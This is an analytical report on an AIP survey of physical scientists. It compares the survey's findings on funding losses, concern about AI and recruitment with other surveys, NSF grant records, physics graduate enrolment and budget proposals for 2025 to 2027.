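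People asked about important issues tend to name problems. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared British polls that asked for the country's most important issue with polls that asked for its most important problem, and found the answers "strikingly similar". Those polls were about national politics, where people may be more used to thinking in terms of problems, but the result makes it reasonable to read most of the votes for funding and public trust as concern. There could be exceptions, such as someone who chose federal funding because they think the government spends too much on research. Reading votes for AI as concern is riskier, because many scientists use AI in their own work and someone could choose it because they expect it to speed up discoveries.

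### The effect of the list and the earlier questions

AI was first in the printed list and public trust second. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that people who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to favor items near the top. Some stop reading once they have found enough acceptable answers. Pew often shuffles its lists for each respondent, but Owens and colleagues do not state whether AIP did this. The printed list is alphabetical except for public trust, which would otherwise have been between "other funding" and "research integrity". AI may therefore be first in print because of alphabetical order, and the online survey may still have shuffled the issues.

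If everyone saw the printed order, AI probably gained only a small advantage from its place in the list. Lau and Kennedy found that, across 40 tick-list questions in Pew's surveys, people chose the first item more often than the last by an average of 3 percentage points. The effect was much larger in one list of personal traits, where 57% ticked whichever trait came first and 42% whichever came last. Subtracting that 15-point gap from AI's share would leave it at 34%, still well ahead of the educational pipeline at 23%. Federal funding was the most frequently chosen issue even though it was sixth in the list.

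The effect of list order could be larger in AIP's survey because respondents could choose only three issues and might use up their choices before reaching the bottom of the list. Most of Pew's questions of this kind let people tick as many items as they liked. Even so, the order is unlikely to explain why these three issues came out on top. It could easily account for a few points of AI's 49%, so the claim that about half of respondents chose AI is less secure than its third place.

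Earlier questions can also influence later answers. In a 2008 Pew poll, 78% of people were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the US, compared with 88% of those who were first asked whether they approved of President George W. Bush. AIP's respondents had just answered six questions, five of them about the effects of recent policy. The first of those five mentioned lost grants, which may have brought federal funding to mind. But the other four were about recruitment, travel and visas, and few people went on to choose visas, so the influence was probably not strong. None of the earlier questions mentioned AI.

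A list of options also reminds people of issues they might not otherwise have thought of. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of the options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. AIP's respondents could write in an issue, and 5% chose "other". If AIP had given them only a blank box, federal funding might still have come first, but probably fewer than half would have written "artificial intelligence".

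### What those who chose AI thought of it

AI was the only issue on which AIP asked a follow-up question. Respondents who had selected AI saw a message saying that they believed it to be an important issue, and then had to choose the best description of the reasoning "behind this concern". The word "concern" implied that they were worried, so someone who had selected AI out of enthusiasm may have felt pushed toward a more cautious answer.

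| Why AI is important | US (881 people) | Abroad (142 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It can be beneficial to our future | 5% | 13% |
| It can be both beneficial and detrimental | 83% | 77% |
| It can be detrimental to our future | 12% | 10% |

McKenzie saw "nuanced feelings about the technology" in the large middle group, but the group may be large because almost anyone can agree that AI *can* be both beneficial and detrimental, whether they expect great benefits with a few drawbacks or the reverse. None of the three fixed answers let people say which side weighed more, though they could choose "other" and explain. The question also referred to "our future" in general, so it is unclear whether people had in mind their own research, their students' homework, jobs or society at large.

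About 120 people (12% of 881 and 10% of 142) chose AI as an important issue and saw it only as detrimental. They make up about 6% of the 2,106 who answered the question about important issues. About 3% chose AI and saw it only as beneficial, and 40% chose it and gave the mixed answer. The remaining 51% or so did not choose AI or skipped the follow-up. Some of them may also see AI as purely harmful but have used their three choices on other issues, such as funding and public trust, so the share of all respondents who hold that view could be higher than 6%.

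## Other surveys on how policy changes affected scientists

Other surveys of scientists since January 2025 have found that between 8% and 56% of respondents had lost funding or had less of it, so AIP's 19% is near the low end. The surveys reached different kinds of scientists, but even within one group, the figures can vary widely depending on the question.

### Canceled grants and shrinking funds

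Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit that studies higher education, surveyed 4,003 researchers at US colleges and universities between September 22 and November 17, 2025. It asked them to tick every statement on a list that applied to them. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) reports that 8% had held a federal grant that the government canceled in 2025. It also reports that 24% had applied to, or considered applying to, a grant program that the government canceled, and that 40% said federal policy had decreased the research money available to them at their institution.

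A canceled grant mostly affects the people working on it, while a canceled program affects everyone who hoped to apply. A general shortage of money can also affect people who have never held a federal grant.

AIP's question falls between these statements. It covered more than grants, but a scientist whose chances of a future grant had worsened would have had no clear reason to report a loss. Based on Ithaka S+R's results, one would expect a figure roughly between 8% and 40%. Ithaka S+R also told people to count a canceled grant even if the agency later reinstated it. AIP gave no such instruction, so a physicist who got a grant back after a court ruling may have ticked "no impact".

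Among natural scientists, 55% had less research money available, compared with 53% of engineers, 28% of mathematicians and 16% of business researchers. Ruediger and colleagues did not break down the 8% by field. The share is probably higher among natural scientists, since the sample also included 357 people in fine art and 266 in English literature, who are less likely to have federal grants.

Ithaka S+R bought 225,663 email addresses from a vendor and reports a response rate of 2.98%, though the 4,003 usable replies are only 1.8% of the addresses. With such a low response rate, the sample could easily be skewed. But most of the questionnaire was about other subjects, such as collaboration and researchers' motivations, so people had less reason to answer it just to complain about federal policy.

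### How much respondents depend on grants

A survey of people who all have federal grants should find more losses than a survey of a society's members. The nearest example comes from medicine. NIH's career development awards, known as K awards, pay part of the salaries of promising early-career researchers. For *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, Shalev, Nowels and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to all 6,118 people they could identify whose awards had begun between 2019 and 2025. From April to June 2025, 1,904 people completed it, or 34% of those with working email addresses.

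Of these, 18% reported significant funding disruptions because of policy changes and 24% reported minor ones. Another 55% had experienced no disruption but worried that they might. Only 2% reported neither.

The 18% is close to AIP's 19% only by coincidence and does not confirm it. Every K-award holder had federal money to lose, but AIP's respondents included retirees. Among those with jobs, 28% mainly taught and 16% mainly cared for patients, according to Owens and colleagues. AIP did not ask who had a grant at the start of 2025. If half of its respondents did, and only they could lose funding, the 19% would mean that 38% of grant holders lost some.

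The K-award holders also answered earlier, when the changes were a few months old, whereas AIP's respondents looked back over a year and a half. More K-award holders may have lost money since their survey, although some may have had grants restored.

Among K-award holders, significant disruptions affected 29% of those with a K99/R00 award, which helps postdoctoral researchers move into independent posts, and 12% of those with a K23, which supports clinical researchers. A quarter of basic scientists reported significant disruptions, compared with 14% of physicians, but this gap disappeared when Shalev and colleagues adjusted for type of award, position and other characteristics.

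Shalev and colleagues compared their respondents with NIH records and found the two groups broadly similar, except that women made up 65% of respondents and 58% of award recipients in 2025. They say people with disrupted grants may have been keener to reply, but some of the worst affected may have been too busy. They found no independent link between respondents' political views and reports of significant disruption, but this is weak evidence against political bias because only 59 respondents called themselves conservative.

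### Surveys in which more than half reported effects

The highest figure comes from SciOPS, a standing panel of researchers whom Arizona State University surveys on science and policy. Its 2026 survey of academic scientists found that 56% had experienced a decrease in research funding since January 2025. Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson, who are affiliated with the panel, wrote in Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* that the sample consisted of 280 scientists at 131 universities, in fields including biology, chemistry, civil and environmental engineering, computer science, geography and public health. They do not mention physics or astronomy, so the survey may include few or no physicists and astronomers, who make up most of AIP's sample.

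SciOPS calls the survey nationally representative but gives no margin of error in its summary. For a random sample of 280, the standard formula gives a margin of about 6 percentage points, or a range from 50% to 62%. The true uncertainty is larger because SciOPS drew its random sample from its own panel, which scientists can sign up for themselves, and panel members can ignore any survey.

The question was also broad. It counted decreases of any size, and research funding rises and falls in ordinary years as grants end and begin. Some of the 56% would probably have had less money in 2025 under any president, but it is hard to know how many without a similar survey from before 2025. About a quarter reported that their state and local funding and their university's internal funding had declined as well, while 9% had received more internal money. Welch and Johnson presume that the increases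 were emergency support. *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, published by the nonprofit Ithaka S+R in October 2026, concluded that universities have limited capacity to withstand a lasting withdrawal of federal support.

A survey of ecologists, evolutionary biologists and marine scientists used almost the same method as AIP's. In June 2026, scientific societies emailed it to more than 36,000 members, some of whom belonged to several societies. The organizers received 1,206 replies and kept 977 after removing suspected bots, duplicates and questionnaires that were less than 30% complete. According to the American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026), budget cuts affected 54% of respondents and funding freezes affected 47%.

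These figures are more than twice AIP's, probably in large part because of how the question was asked, since a scientist can be affected by budget cuts without losing any funding. In the 2025 round of the same survey, one respondent described a department that had hired only one graduate student because it feared cuts that had not yet happened. Ecologists may also have lost more than physicists, since many study climate and biodiversity or work closely with federal agencies that have shed staff.

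The surveys' subjects may also have attracted different people. AIP invited its members to answer questions about their careers and current issues, while the ecologists' societies asked specifically about the effects of federal policy. The Wildlife Society, which took part in the 2025 round, acknowledged that the people most harmed may have been more likely to reply, and that government employees and immigrants may have stayed silent for fear of retaliation. In that round, 83% of nearly 1,400 respondents thought federal policies had had an "extremely negative impact" or caused "irreparable harm" to their field, and 2% supported the changes.

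*Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* (Hammond, Flores and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 people recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Half rated the professional impact of the cuts at 8 or more out of 10. The survey is too small to give a useful rate, since even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

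### Which funding figures are comparable

| Survey | Respondents | Date | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruediger and colleagues | 4,003 US academics in all fields | Autumn 2025 | Government canceled their grant | 8% |
| Ruediger and colleagues | Same | Autumn 2025 | Less research money available | 40% (natural scientists 55%) |
| Shalev and colleagues | 1,904 K-award holders | Spring 2025 | Significant funding disruption | 18% |
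| Shalev and colleagues | Same | Spring 2025 | Any funding disruption | 42% |
| Owens and colleagues | 2,185 members of physical science societies | Summer 2026 | Lost funding for a planned activity | 19% |
| American Society of Naturalists | 977 members of ecology, evolution and marine science societies | June 2026 | Affected by budget cuts | 54% |
| SciOPS | 280 academic scientists | 2026 | Decreased research funding | 56% |

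The most comparable figures are SciOPS's 56% and the 55% of natural scientists in Ithaka S+R's survey. Both groups worked at US universities, and both questions were about having less money for research. Because the two organizations found their respondents in different ways, the close agreement makes it more likely that around half of academic natural scientists have had less research money. However, scientists with less money may have been more willing to reply to both surveys.

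Comparing AIP's 19% with either figure doesn't show that physicists have suffered less than other scientists. A reasonable comparison would require AIP to publish the rate for respondents employed at universities, about a third of its sample. That rate could be much higher than 19%. If 35% of university respondents had lost funding and 11% of everyone else had, the overall result would still be 19%. Even then, AIP's question about specific losses is closer to Ithaka S+R's question about canceled grants than to SciOPS's question about decreased funding.

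In the SciOPS survey, 70% of scientists reported that they had become less able to recruit international students or postdoctoral researchers, close to the 74% of AIP's US respondents who saw harm to foreign recruitment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because SciOPS asked scientists about their own ability to recruit, while AIP asked for an opinion about the whole country. The SciOPS figure is better evidence of what is happening in laboratories, though it comes from fewer people and mostly from other fields. It also suggests that AIP's respondents were not just repeating what they had read in the news.

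### Plans to leave academia or the United States

AIP did not ask whether people planned to leave their careers or the country. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) report the best-known survey on these plans. They were already studying the management of 2,466 biomedical laboratories when the new administration began to change research policy. In March 2025 they sent a short questionnaire to the 13,240 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers listed as members of those laboratories. They received 916 complete responses and reported a response rate of 8.3%, although 916 is 6.9% of the full list.

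They asked three questions, each about "now" and about "six months ago".

| Answer | Six months earlier, as recalled | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in the US | 93% | 72% |
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Satisfied with or neutral about having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

The weakness of this design is that the scientists reported their September 2024 views from memory in March 2025, when they knew what had happened since. Nobody had asked most of them at the time. A student who had never thought about emigrating would probably remember having been very likely to stay. Current mood also affects memory. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), a study of more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France, found that unhappy people tend to exaggerate how much their lives have worsened. If 85% of the young scientists had really expected to stay in the US, instead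 of the 93% who remembered expecting to, the drop would be 13 points instead of 21.

Azoulay and colleagues could test for this bias because 262 of the respondents had answered the question about their PhD in telephone interviews before the end of 2024. Comparing those answers with the respondents' later memories showed no sign of it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). The fall in satisfaction is therefore the most secure of the three results. The interviews did not ask about staying in academia or the US, so those results cannot be checked in the same way.

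Even if the respondents' memories are accurate, the cause of the changes is uncertain. Some doctoral students lose interest in academic careers every year as they learn how few permanent jobs there are, and Azoulay and colleagues have no figures from a normal six-month period for comparison. The 21-point drop in the share likely to stay in the US is harder to explain that way.

Accounts of the survey differ on which group's share likely to stay in the country fell more. In *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*, published in *Physics Today*, Feder (2026) reported a fall of about 31 points among people who had been undergraduates in the US and 16 points among those who had studied abroad. Agarwal, in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, reported a larger fall among foreign trainees. Agarwal is probably right, and Feder seems to have reversed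 the numbers. Since 39% of respondents had a foreign undergraduate degree, a fall of 31 points among them and 16 among the others gives an overall fall of about 22 points, close to the published 21, while Feder's version would give 25.

Surveys of scientists' plans also overstate how many leave. Sadun told the Harvard Gazette that she knew several scientists who had moved but that people often don't follow through on their plans. In Ithaka S+R's survey that autumn, only 4% of academics had moved abroad or applied for an academic job there in 2025 because of restrictions on their research. Ithaka's respondents were mostly more settled than the biomedical trainees, and the question excluded those who wanted to leave for other reasons, so the gap between plans and actions is smaller than these figures suggest. Records of where new PhDs go are a better guide to how many leave.

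Scientists in other surveys have also reconsidered their careers. Among the K-award holders, 70% felt less likely to continue doing research than a year earlier, and 5% felt more likely. In the SciOPS survey, 47% of scientists were exploring retirement. Feder cautions that biomedical researchers rely more on NIH than physical scientists do, so policy changes have affected the two groups differently.

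### Physics and astronomy students

One survey has asked people in physics and astronomy the same question since before 2025. Every three years, the honor society Sigma Pi Sigma holds a Physics and Astronomy Congress for undergraduates, where organizers ask students to choose up to two of the most important issues facing them and their peers. Clardy, Conrad and Wright (2026), in *Undergraduate students grapple with an uncertain future*, published the results for the 483 students who answered in 2025 alongside those from earlier congresses. These are the issues that changed most or ranked highest:

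| Issue | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics or astronomy as a career | 15% | 15% | 16% | 34% |
| Research funding | 22% | 17% | 9% | 31% |
| Burnout | 5% | Not listed | 41% | 20% |
| Impostor syndrome | 25% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| Science in politics | 2% | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Mental health | 6% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Diversity in the field | 28% | 17% | 11% | 6% |

The share of students choosing careers was almost constant for three congresses and then doubled. The share choosing funding more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, but it was unusually low in 2022, when many of the students' choices went to burnout after the pandemic. The increase since 2016 was much smaller, and may have been even smaller than the table suggests, because the published shares for 2016 add up to only 158%, compared with between 192% and 196% in later years. If students in 2016 had used as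 many of their choices as those in 2025, about 27% might have picked funding.

Because students had only two choices, those who stopped choosing mental health in 2025 may have felt no better but considered jobs more urgent. In written comments, many blamed burnout and anxiety partly on competition for a shrinking number of opportunities.

Different students attend each congress, and those who attend are probably more committed to physics than most undergraduates. In 2025 the students discussed their concerns in small groups before filling in the questionnaire, which may have led more of them to give the same few answers. Clardy and colleagues do not say whether the discussions also came first at earlier congresses.

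The students' 31% for research funding isn't directly comparable with the 74% of AIP's respondents who chose federal funding, because AIP's respondents could choose three of eleven named issues and the students only two of sixteen. If everyone had used all their choices and picked at random, each issue would have received 27% in AIP's survey and 12.5% in the students'. Both groups chose funding at between two and a half and three times those rates. Among students, whether physics would lead to a career ranked slightly higher than funding, but AIP's list had no equivalent option.

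## Records of grants, enrolment and departures from the US

NSF publishes a record of every grant it makes, so anyone can count them without a survey. Its Directorate for Mathematical and Physical Sciences (MPS) funds university research in astronomy, chemistry, materials, mathematics and physics. By early September 2026, with less than a month left in FY 2026, MPS had made 31% fewer grants than it had by that date in an average year from 2000 to 2024, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026).

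### NSF's new awards

*Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) compared the number of grants in each field with the field's average for 2021 to 2024. Astronomy grants were down by half, materials research by more than 40%, chemistry and mathematics by more than 30%, and physics by about 13%, though physics funding fell further than the number of grants. Marcel Agüeros, president of AAS, told Zhang that physicists had no reason to take a "victory lap".

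Judging by NSF's grants, astronomers were more likely than physicists to lose funding. Astronomers are overrepresented in AIP's survey, which probably raised its 19% figure for lost funding.

Across all fields, NSF's new awards fell in two steps:

| Fiscal year | New awards | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024, yearly average | 11,380 | Agarwal |
| 2025 | 8,650 | Ross |
| 2026, up to September 17 | 6,200 | Quinn |

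The first figure comes from Agarwal's *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, written for the Association of American Universities. The second is from Ross's *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026), published by Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks federal research grants. NSF last made so few awards in 1985. The third is from Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making grants for the year, so the final total for FY 2026 is probably just slightly higher than 6,200.

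Totals vary slightly with the counting method. Ross's total includes some renewals and some grants that moved with a scientist between universities, although he tried to filter these out. Briefly's summary of an analysis in *Science* gives 8,800 new research grants for FY 2025. These differences are small compared with a drop of about 5,000 awards a year.

Mid-year counts exaggerated the shortfall in grants. By July 5, 2026, NSF had made 2,179 grants, 63% fewer than its 2021 to 2024 average for that date, but by mid-September its total was about 45% below the average for a whole year. MPS had made 550 grants by July 5, compared with an average of 1,350. AIP ran its survey that summer, so some respondents may have given up on grants that reached them in August or September.

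### Why awards fell more than the budget

Congress cut NSF's budget by only 3.4% for FY 2026, to $8.75 billion. Even that may overstate the change, because the FY 2025 total in AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* (2026) includes $234 million in emergency money for large equipment and facilities, which the administration declined to spend. Without that money, the cut would be less than 1%.

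In FY 2025, NSF committed about $8.17 billion, roughly as much as the year before, but made a fifth fewer new research grants, mainly because it paid for more future years of grants in advance, a practice called forward funding. It made 1,100 new grants that it pays year by year, down from 2,600, and paid early for later years of some existing grants. An anonymous employee told *Science* that NSF wanted to owe less in future years in case Trump's proposed budget cut went through. Ross estimates that the projects NSF started in FY 2025 have total budgets of about $6 billion, over 25% less than those started the year before.

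By mid-September of FY 2026, NSF had also committed less money, $6.3 billion compared with $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, attributes the fall in awards mainly to $1 billion that NSF had put in a central account, where its regular programs could not use it. That is more than half of the $1.8 billion shortfall. NSF also continued forward funding. Its staff said that in most cases they could no longer make grants paid year by year, and Grant Witness found that NSF was paying off older grants of this kind in lump sums.

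One memo shows how the central account affected the physical sciences. Mervis's *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* quotes the June 18 memo, in which the head of a unit within MPS told program managers that the unit's budget was 30% below its FY 2025 level of about $260 million, a cut of nearly $80 million. They learned this five months after Congress had approved the money. Program managers are reluctant to recommend grants before they know how much they can spend, so the late decision also helps explain why the July counts were so low.

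Mervis's sources suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion program that NSF had announced in May to turn discoveries into products. About half a dozen teams would each receive up to $300 million over six years. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the FY 2026 budget had contained no money for the program. An employee quoted by *Nature* said that most of the $1 billion was for "Grand Research Challenges" in subjects such as advanced materials and AI. In September NSF confirmed that it was planning the challenges, but it has not publicly accounted for the $1 billion.

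Congress had tried to prevent such a shift by instructing NSF, in a report accompanying the FY 2026 spending bill, to cut no directorate by more than 5% from its FY 2024 level. Such instructions usually lack the force of law. This one applies to each directorate as a whole, so a 30% cut to one unit does not prove that NSF disobeyed it. But Mervis reported cuts of 20% to 30% or more in hundreds of programs, and Senate appropriators have since criticized the administration for not complying.

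NSF's spokesperson gave Physics Today two explanations for the low number of awards. The first was that the government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed grants. That can account for a slow start but hardly for a shortfall of thousands of grants in September. The second was that NSF now prefers longer and larger awards, which reduce paperwork for researchers. This explanation fits physics poorly, since Agüeros inferred that the amount per award in the field had fallen.

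The administration defends the new approach as a better way to choose research. According to AIP's *The Week of Sept 14, 2026* (2026), NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, described a "portfolio-based approach" built around the agency's priorities instead of the questions scientists propose. NSF also plans to try very short applications with quick decisions, and "golden tickets" that let one reviewer save a proposal the panel would reject. The agency wants to double the scientific productivity of each research dollar by 2036. Some of these ideas may work, and NSF is setting up an office to test them, but it cut the older programs before it had any results.

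By July 5, NSF had committed $2.2 billion, compared with $2.7 billion a year earlier and an average of $3.4 billion in 2021 to 2024, according to Grant Witness. These figures contradict the argument Republicans on the House Science Committee made in June that NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with earlier years.

NSF might still spend whatever remained of its FY 2026 appropriation on research. It has two years to use each appropriation, so this money is available until September 2027. Kei Koizumi told Physics Today that the agency has traditionally committed its money in the first year.

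### Terminated grants

Grant terminations drew more attention than the fall in new awards but explain little of that fall, because ending a grant from an earlier year does not use up money for new ones. According to *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026), NSF terminated more than 1,600 research grants in 2025, nearly half of them for the study of science education. Courts have since reinstated many of the grants.

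NSF made about 7,900 fewer new awards in FY 2025 and FY 2026 combined than it would have at its 2021 to 2024 rate. That is almost five times the number of grants it terminated, including those later reinstated. A physicist who lost NSF money is therefore more likely to have missed out on a new grant than to have had an existing one canceled. AIP's question did not specify whether missing out on a new grant counts as lost funding.

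### Forward funding over several years

Suppose an agency has $10 million a year and supports 50 five-year grants, each costing $0.2 million a year. Ten grants end every year and ten new ones begin. If the agency starts paying for each new grant in full at the start, each new grant costs $1 million that year. The agency still owes $8 million that year on the 40 grants under way, so the remaining $2 million pays for only two new grants instead of ten.

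The effect fades as the older grants run out:

| Year | Older grants still being paid | Cost of these | Left for new grants | New grants | All grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | $8 million | $2 million | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 | $8 million | $2 million | 2 | 42 |
| 2 | 30 | $6 million | $4 million | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 20 | $4 million | $6 million | 6 | 32 |
| 4 | 10 | $2 million | $8 million | 8 | 30 |
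| 5 | 0 | $0 | $10 million | 10 | 30 |

Although the agency spends its full $10 million every year, it starts only 30 grants in the first five years instead of 50. By the fifth year it is again starting ten a year, but the number of active grants does not return to 50 until the ninth year.

If the agency also pays off the ten older grants that have two years left, it spends $4 million on them in the first year instead of $2 million and has nothing left for new grants. It then has $2 million more to spend in the second year.

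The effect should be weaker at NSF than in this example, because NSF was already paying for most of its grants in full at the start. The 2,600 grants that it began paying year by year in FY 2024 were probably about a quarter of its new research grants. Paying in advance also protects a project's funding from cuts by a future Congress, and Grant Witness, though critical of the administration, accepts that the practice can be financially prudent. It objects that such a quick change leaves a gap, during which students who might have started research careers do something else.

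In 2024 NSF committed $228 million to 2,036 new graduate fellows, about $112,000 each. In 2025 it committed $387 million to only 1,500, about $258,000 each, because it had begun to set aside all three years of support at once. Grant Witness expected only about 1,100 new fellowships in 2026 if this practice continued. NSF instead awarded nearly 2,600, a record, so the agency can choose to reverse such a cut. It plans to award 1,500 again in 2027.

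### The Department of Energy, NASA and NIH

The other agencies' budgets also changed little in FY 2026. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which pays for more physical science than any other part of the government, received $8.4 billion, up from $8.24 billion, according to Mervis. NASA's science programs received $7.25 billion, a cut of 1.1%.

Even so, Grant Witness writes that the administration has used forward funding to reduce the number of awards at the Office of Science too, but gives no figures. In February, NASA paused new spending on 17 science projects while it waited for guidance from the White House budget office, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026). The projects included major missions that astronomers and planetary scientists had ranked as priorities.

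NSF is nevertheless the most important of the three for university scientists. Much of the Department of Energy's money goes to national laboratories, and more of NASA's goes to businesses than to universities. NSF has been the largest federal funder of university research in the physical sciences in every year but one since 2003.

Medical physicists depend more on NIH. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that NIH committed its full budget in FY 2025 and FY 2026, but the number of grants fell in both years. According to Grant Witness, NIH linked a 15% drop in new awards in 2025 to forward funding.

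### Comparing the award counts with the 19%

The records confirm that many physical scientists lost funding or failed to get it. They less clearly support a figure as high as 19%, but a rough calculation can help check it.

MPS has made about 2,000 grants or more a year since the 2000s, so a 31% shortfall in FY 2026 would be roughly 620 grants. If each grant would have supported four people, about 2,500 people missed out on support. Assuming the same number for FY 2025, when the shortfall was smaller, would bring the total to 5,000. Many of them would be mathematicians and chemists, who mostly belong to societies outside AIP's federation. By comparison, 19% of the more than 100,000 members of AIP's core societies would be at least 19,000 people.

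NSF's missing grants alone are therefore too few to explain a loss of 19% across the federation. The rest would have to come from the Department of Energy, NASA and NIH, from terminated grants, or from smaller losses such as canceled travel money. Several applicants may also have counted on the same missing grant. These losses could be large, but the calculation is another reason to suspect that people who had lost funding were more likely to answer AIP's survey.

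### Federal money for AI in science

While NSF's regular programs shrank, the administration put new money into AI for research. Its main program is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose another 278 projects. They involve 342 institutions, including 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The largest project, on AI and nuclear energy, will get $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total. The others will get an average of roughly $0.9 million each. The department is contributing more than $250 million.

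Other sums in the announcement are harder to interpret. Companies and other partners pledged over $800 million, but this may include goods and services. Google's $40 million, for example, is credit for its own AI and computing services. NASA's administrator expected his agency to contribute more than $100 million over the next few years. The Department of Defense planned over $200 million for FY 2026 and $1.3 billion for FY 2027.

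Some of the money goes to physicists for work they would want to do anyway. At Fermilab near Chicago, one project will use AI to adjust the settings of Mu2e, an experiment that searches for muons turning into electrons. Sarah Demers, who works on it, called the help "a godsend" in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*. A physicist in such a project may have gained federal money since January 2025, but AIP's survey had no answer option for that.

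It is not clear how much of the money for Genesis came out of other research. The Office of Science's budget grew by about $160 million in FY 2026, less than either round of awards. Unless the department took the money from other accounts or spread it over several years, it must have had less for everything else. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to AIP's news service.

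The connection is better documented at NSF, because the agency held back money from regular programs and *Nature*'s source linked most of it to challenges that include AI. But not all AI researchers benefited. NSF's computing directorate, which funds much academic AI research, had made 474 grants by July 5, compared with an average of 838 by that date in 2021 to 2024. The agencies were putting AI money into a few large initiatives they had chosen, while individual computer scientists had fewer grants to apply for.

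### The FY 2027 budget

Congress has until December 11, 2026, to agree on a budget for the current fiscal year or extend the stopgap law again. For NSF, the proposals are far apart:

| Proposal for NSF | Amount | Change from FY 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $3.96 billion | −55% |
| House Appropriations Committee | $7 billion | −20% |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | $8.83 billion | +1% |

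The amounts come from the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole.

Last year Congress rejected a cut to NSF of about the same size, so the final figure will probably be closer to the House or Senate proposal than to the president's. But in FY 2026 the appropriation alone has not determined how many scientists get grants, and the instructions that accompany it may matter as much as the amount. The Senate's draft would require NSF to announce funding opportunities on time, and it rejects the president's plan to close the directorate for social and behavioral science. The House draft gives the agency more discretion.

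In August, NSF announced 12 new calls for proposals worth over $1.5 billion, which it described as support for foundational research. Zhang found that NSF expects to award over 30% fewer grants through these calls in every MPS field except physics, where it expects to award 10% fewer. Those estimates could change once Congress passes a budget.

### First-year graduate students in physics

Research grants fund many graduate students, so departments with less money tend to admit fewer of them. The number of first-year students in US physics departments that award PhDs fell by 8%, or 270 people, in fall 2025, according to *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions* (Mulvey and Owens, 2026). This was the largest drop since 1994, excluding the pandemic year of 2020. The number of domestic students fell by 5% (99) and the number of international students by 11% (171).

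AIP gets these figures by asking every physics department in the country how many students it has enrolled. Mulvey and Owens's numbers cover only first-year students, though other accounts, including Feder's, describe the 8% as a fall in physics PhD enrollment. An 8% smaller first-year class reduces total enrollment by little more than 1% if students stay for six years and the other classes remain the same size.

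Feder reports that an initial analysis suggests first-year enrolment will drop a further 13% to 18% in fall 2026. AIP's early estimates have varied in accuracy. In April 2025, it predicted a 13% fall for that autumn, based on little more than departments' worries. By December, with returns from 60% of departments, it estimated 7% to 9%, which proved right. If the new range also rests on early returns, it is probably close. Together, the two declines would leave first-year classes 20% to 25% smaller than in fall 2024.

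Funding and visa problems both seem to have contributed to the decline in enrollment. Mulvey and Owens note that departments had made most of their offers for fall 2025 before the worst uncertainty began. Still, a third of the departments had planned a smaller class, most often citing lost or uncertain federal funding, according to APS News' *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025* (2026). More than half of the departments had at least one student who accepted an offer but did not enroll, and 88% of those students were not US citizens. A pause in issuing visas in summer 2025 and the closer checks that followed may have kept some of them away, but AIP had not asked about such cases before, so it is unclear how unusual the number was.

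For fall 2026, the problem has shifted toward international students. Of the 81 PhD-granting departments that answered a questionnaire in spring 2026, over 60% had received fewer international applications than the year before, and 55% had made fewer international offers. About as many departments reported increases for American students as reported decreases. These answers are less reliable than the enrollment counts because only 102 of the 290 departments AIP contacted replied. They are consistent with AIP's survey, in which 74% of US respondents thought federal policy had harmed the recruitment of foreign scientists.

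Applications and offers are also declining for different reasons. A department may reject students it can no longer pay, while applicants may avoid a country where they fear losing a visa. One department head said that international applications had fallen by over 30% and that the department was making fewer offers because of its research budget.

Some cases in astronomy have been more extreme than the average for physics. The public radio station KNKX (2025) reported that the University of Washington's astronomy department had decided to admit no graduate students for the 2026–27 academic year. Emily Levesque, a professor in the department, said it could not promise students years of support because it could not predict how many grants it would have. She had helped the AAS with a survey that found dozens of astronomy programs were shrinking or canceling their admissions.

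### New PhDs who left the country

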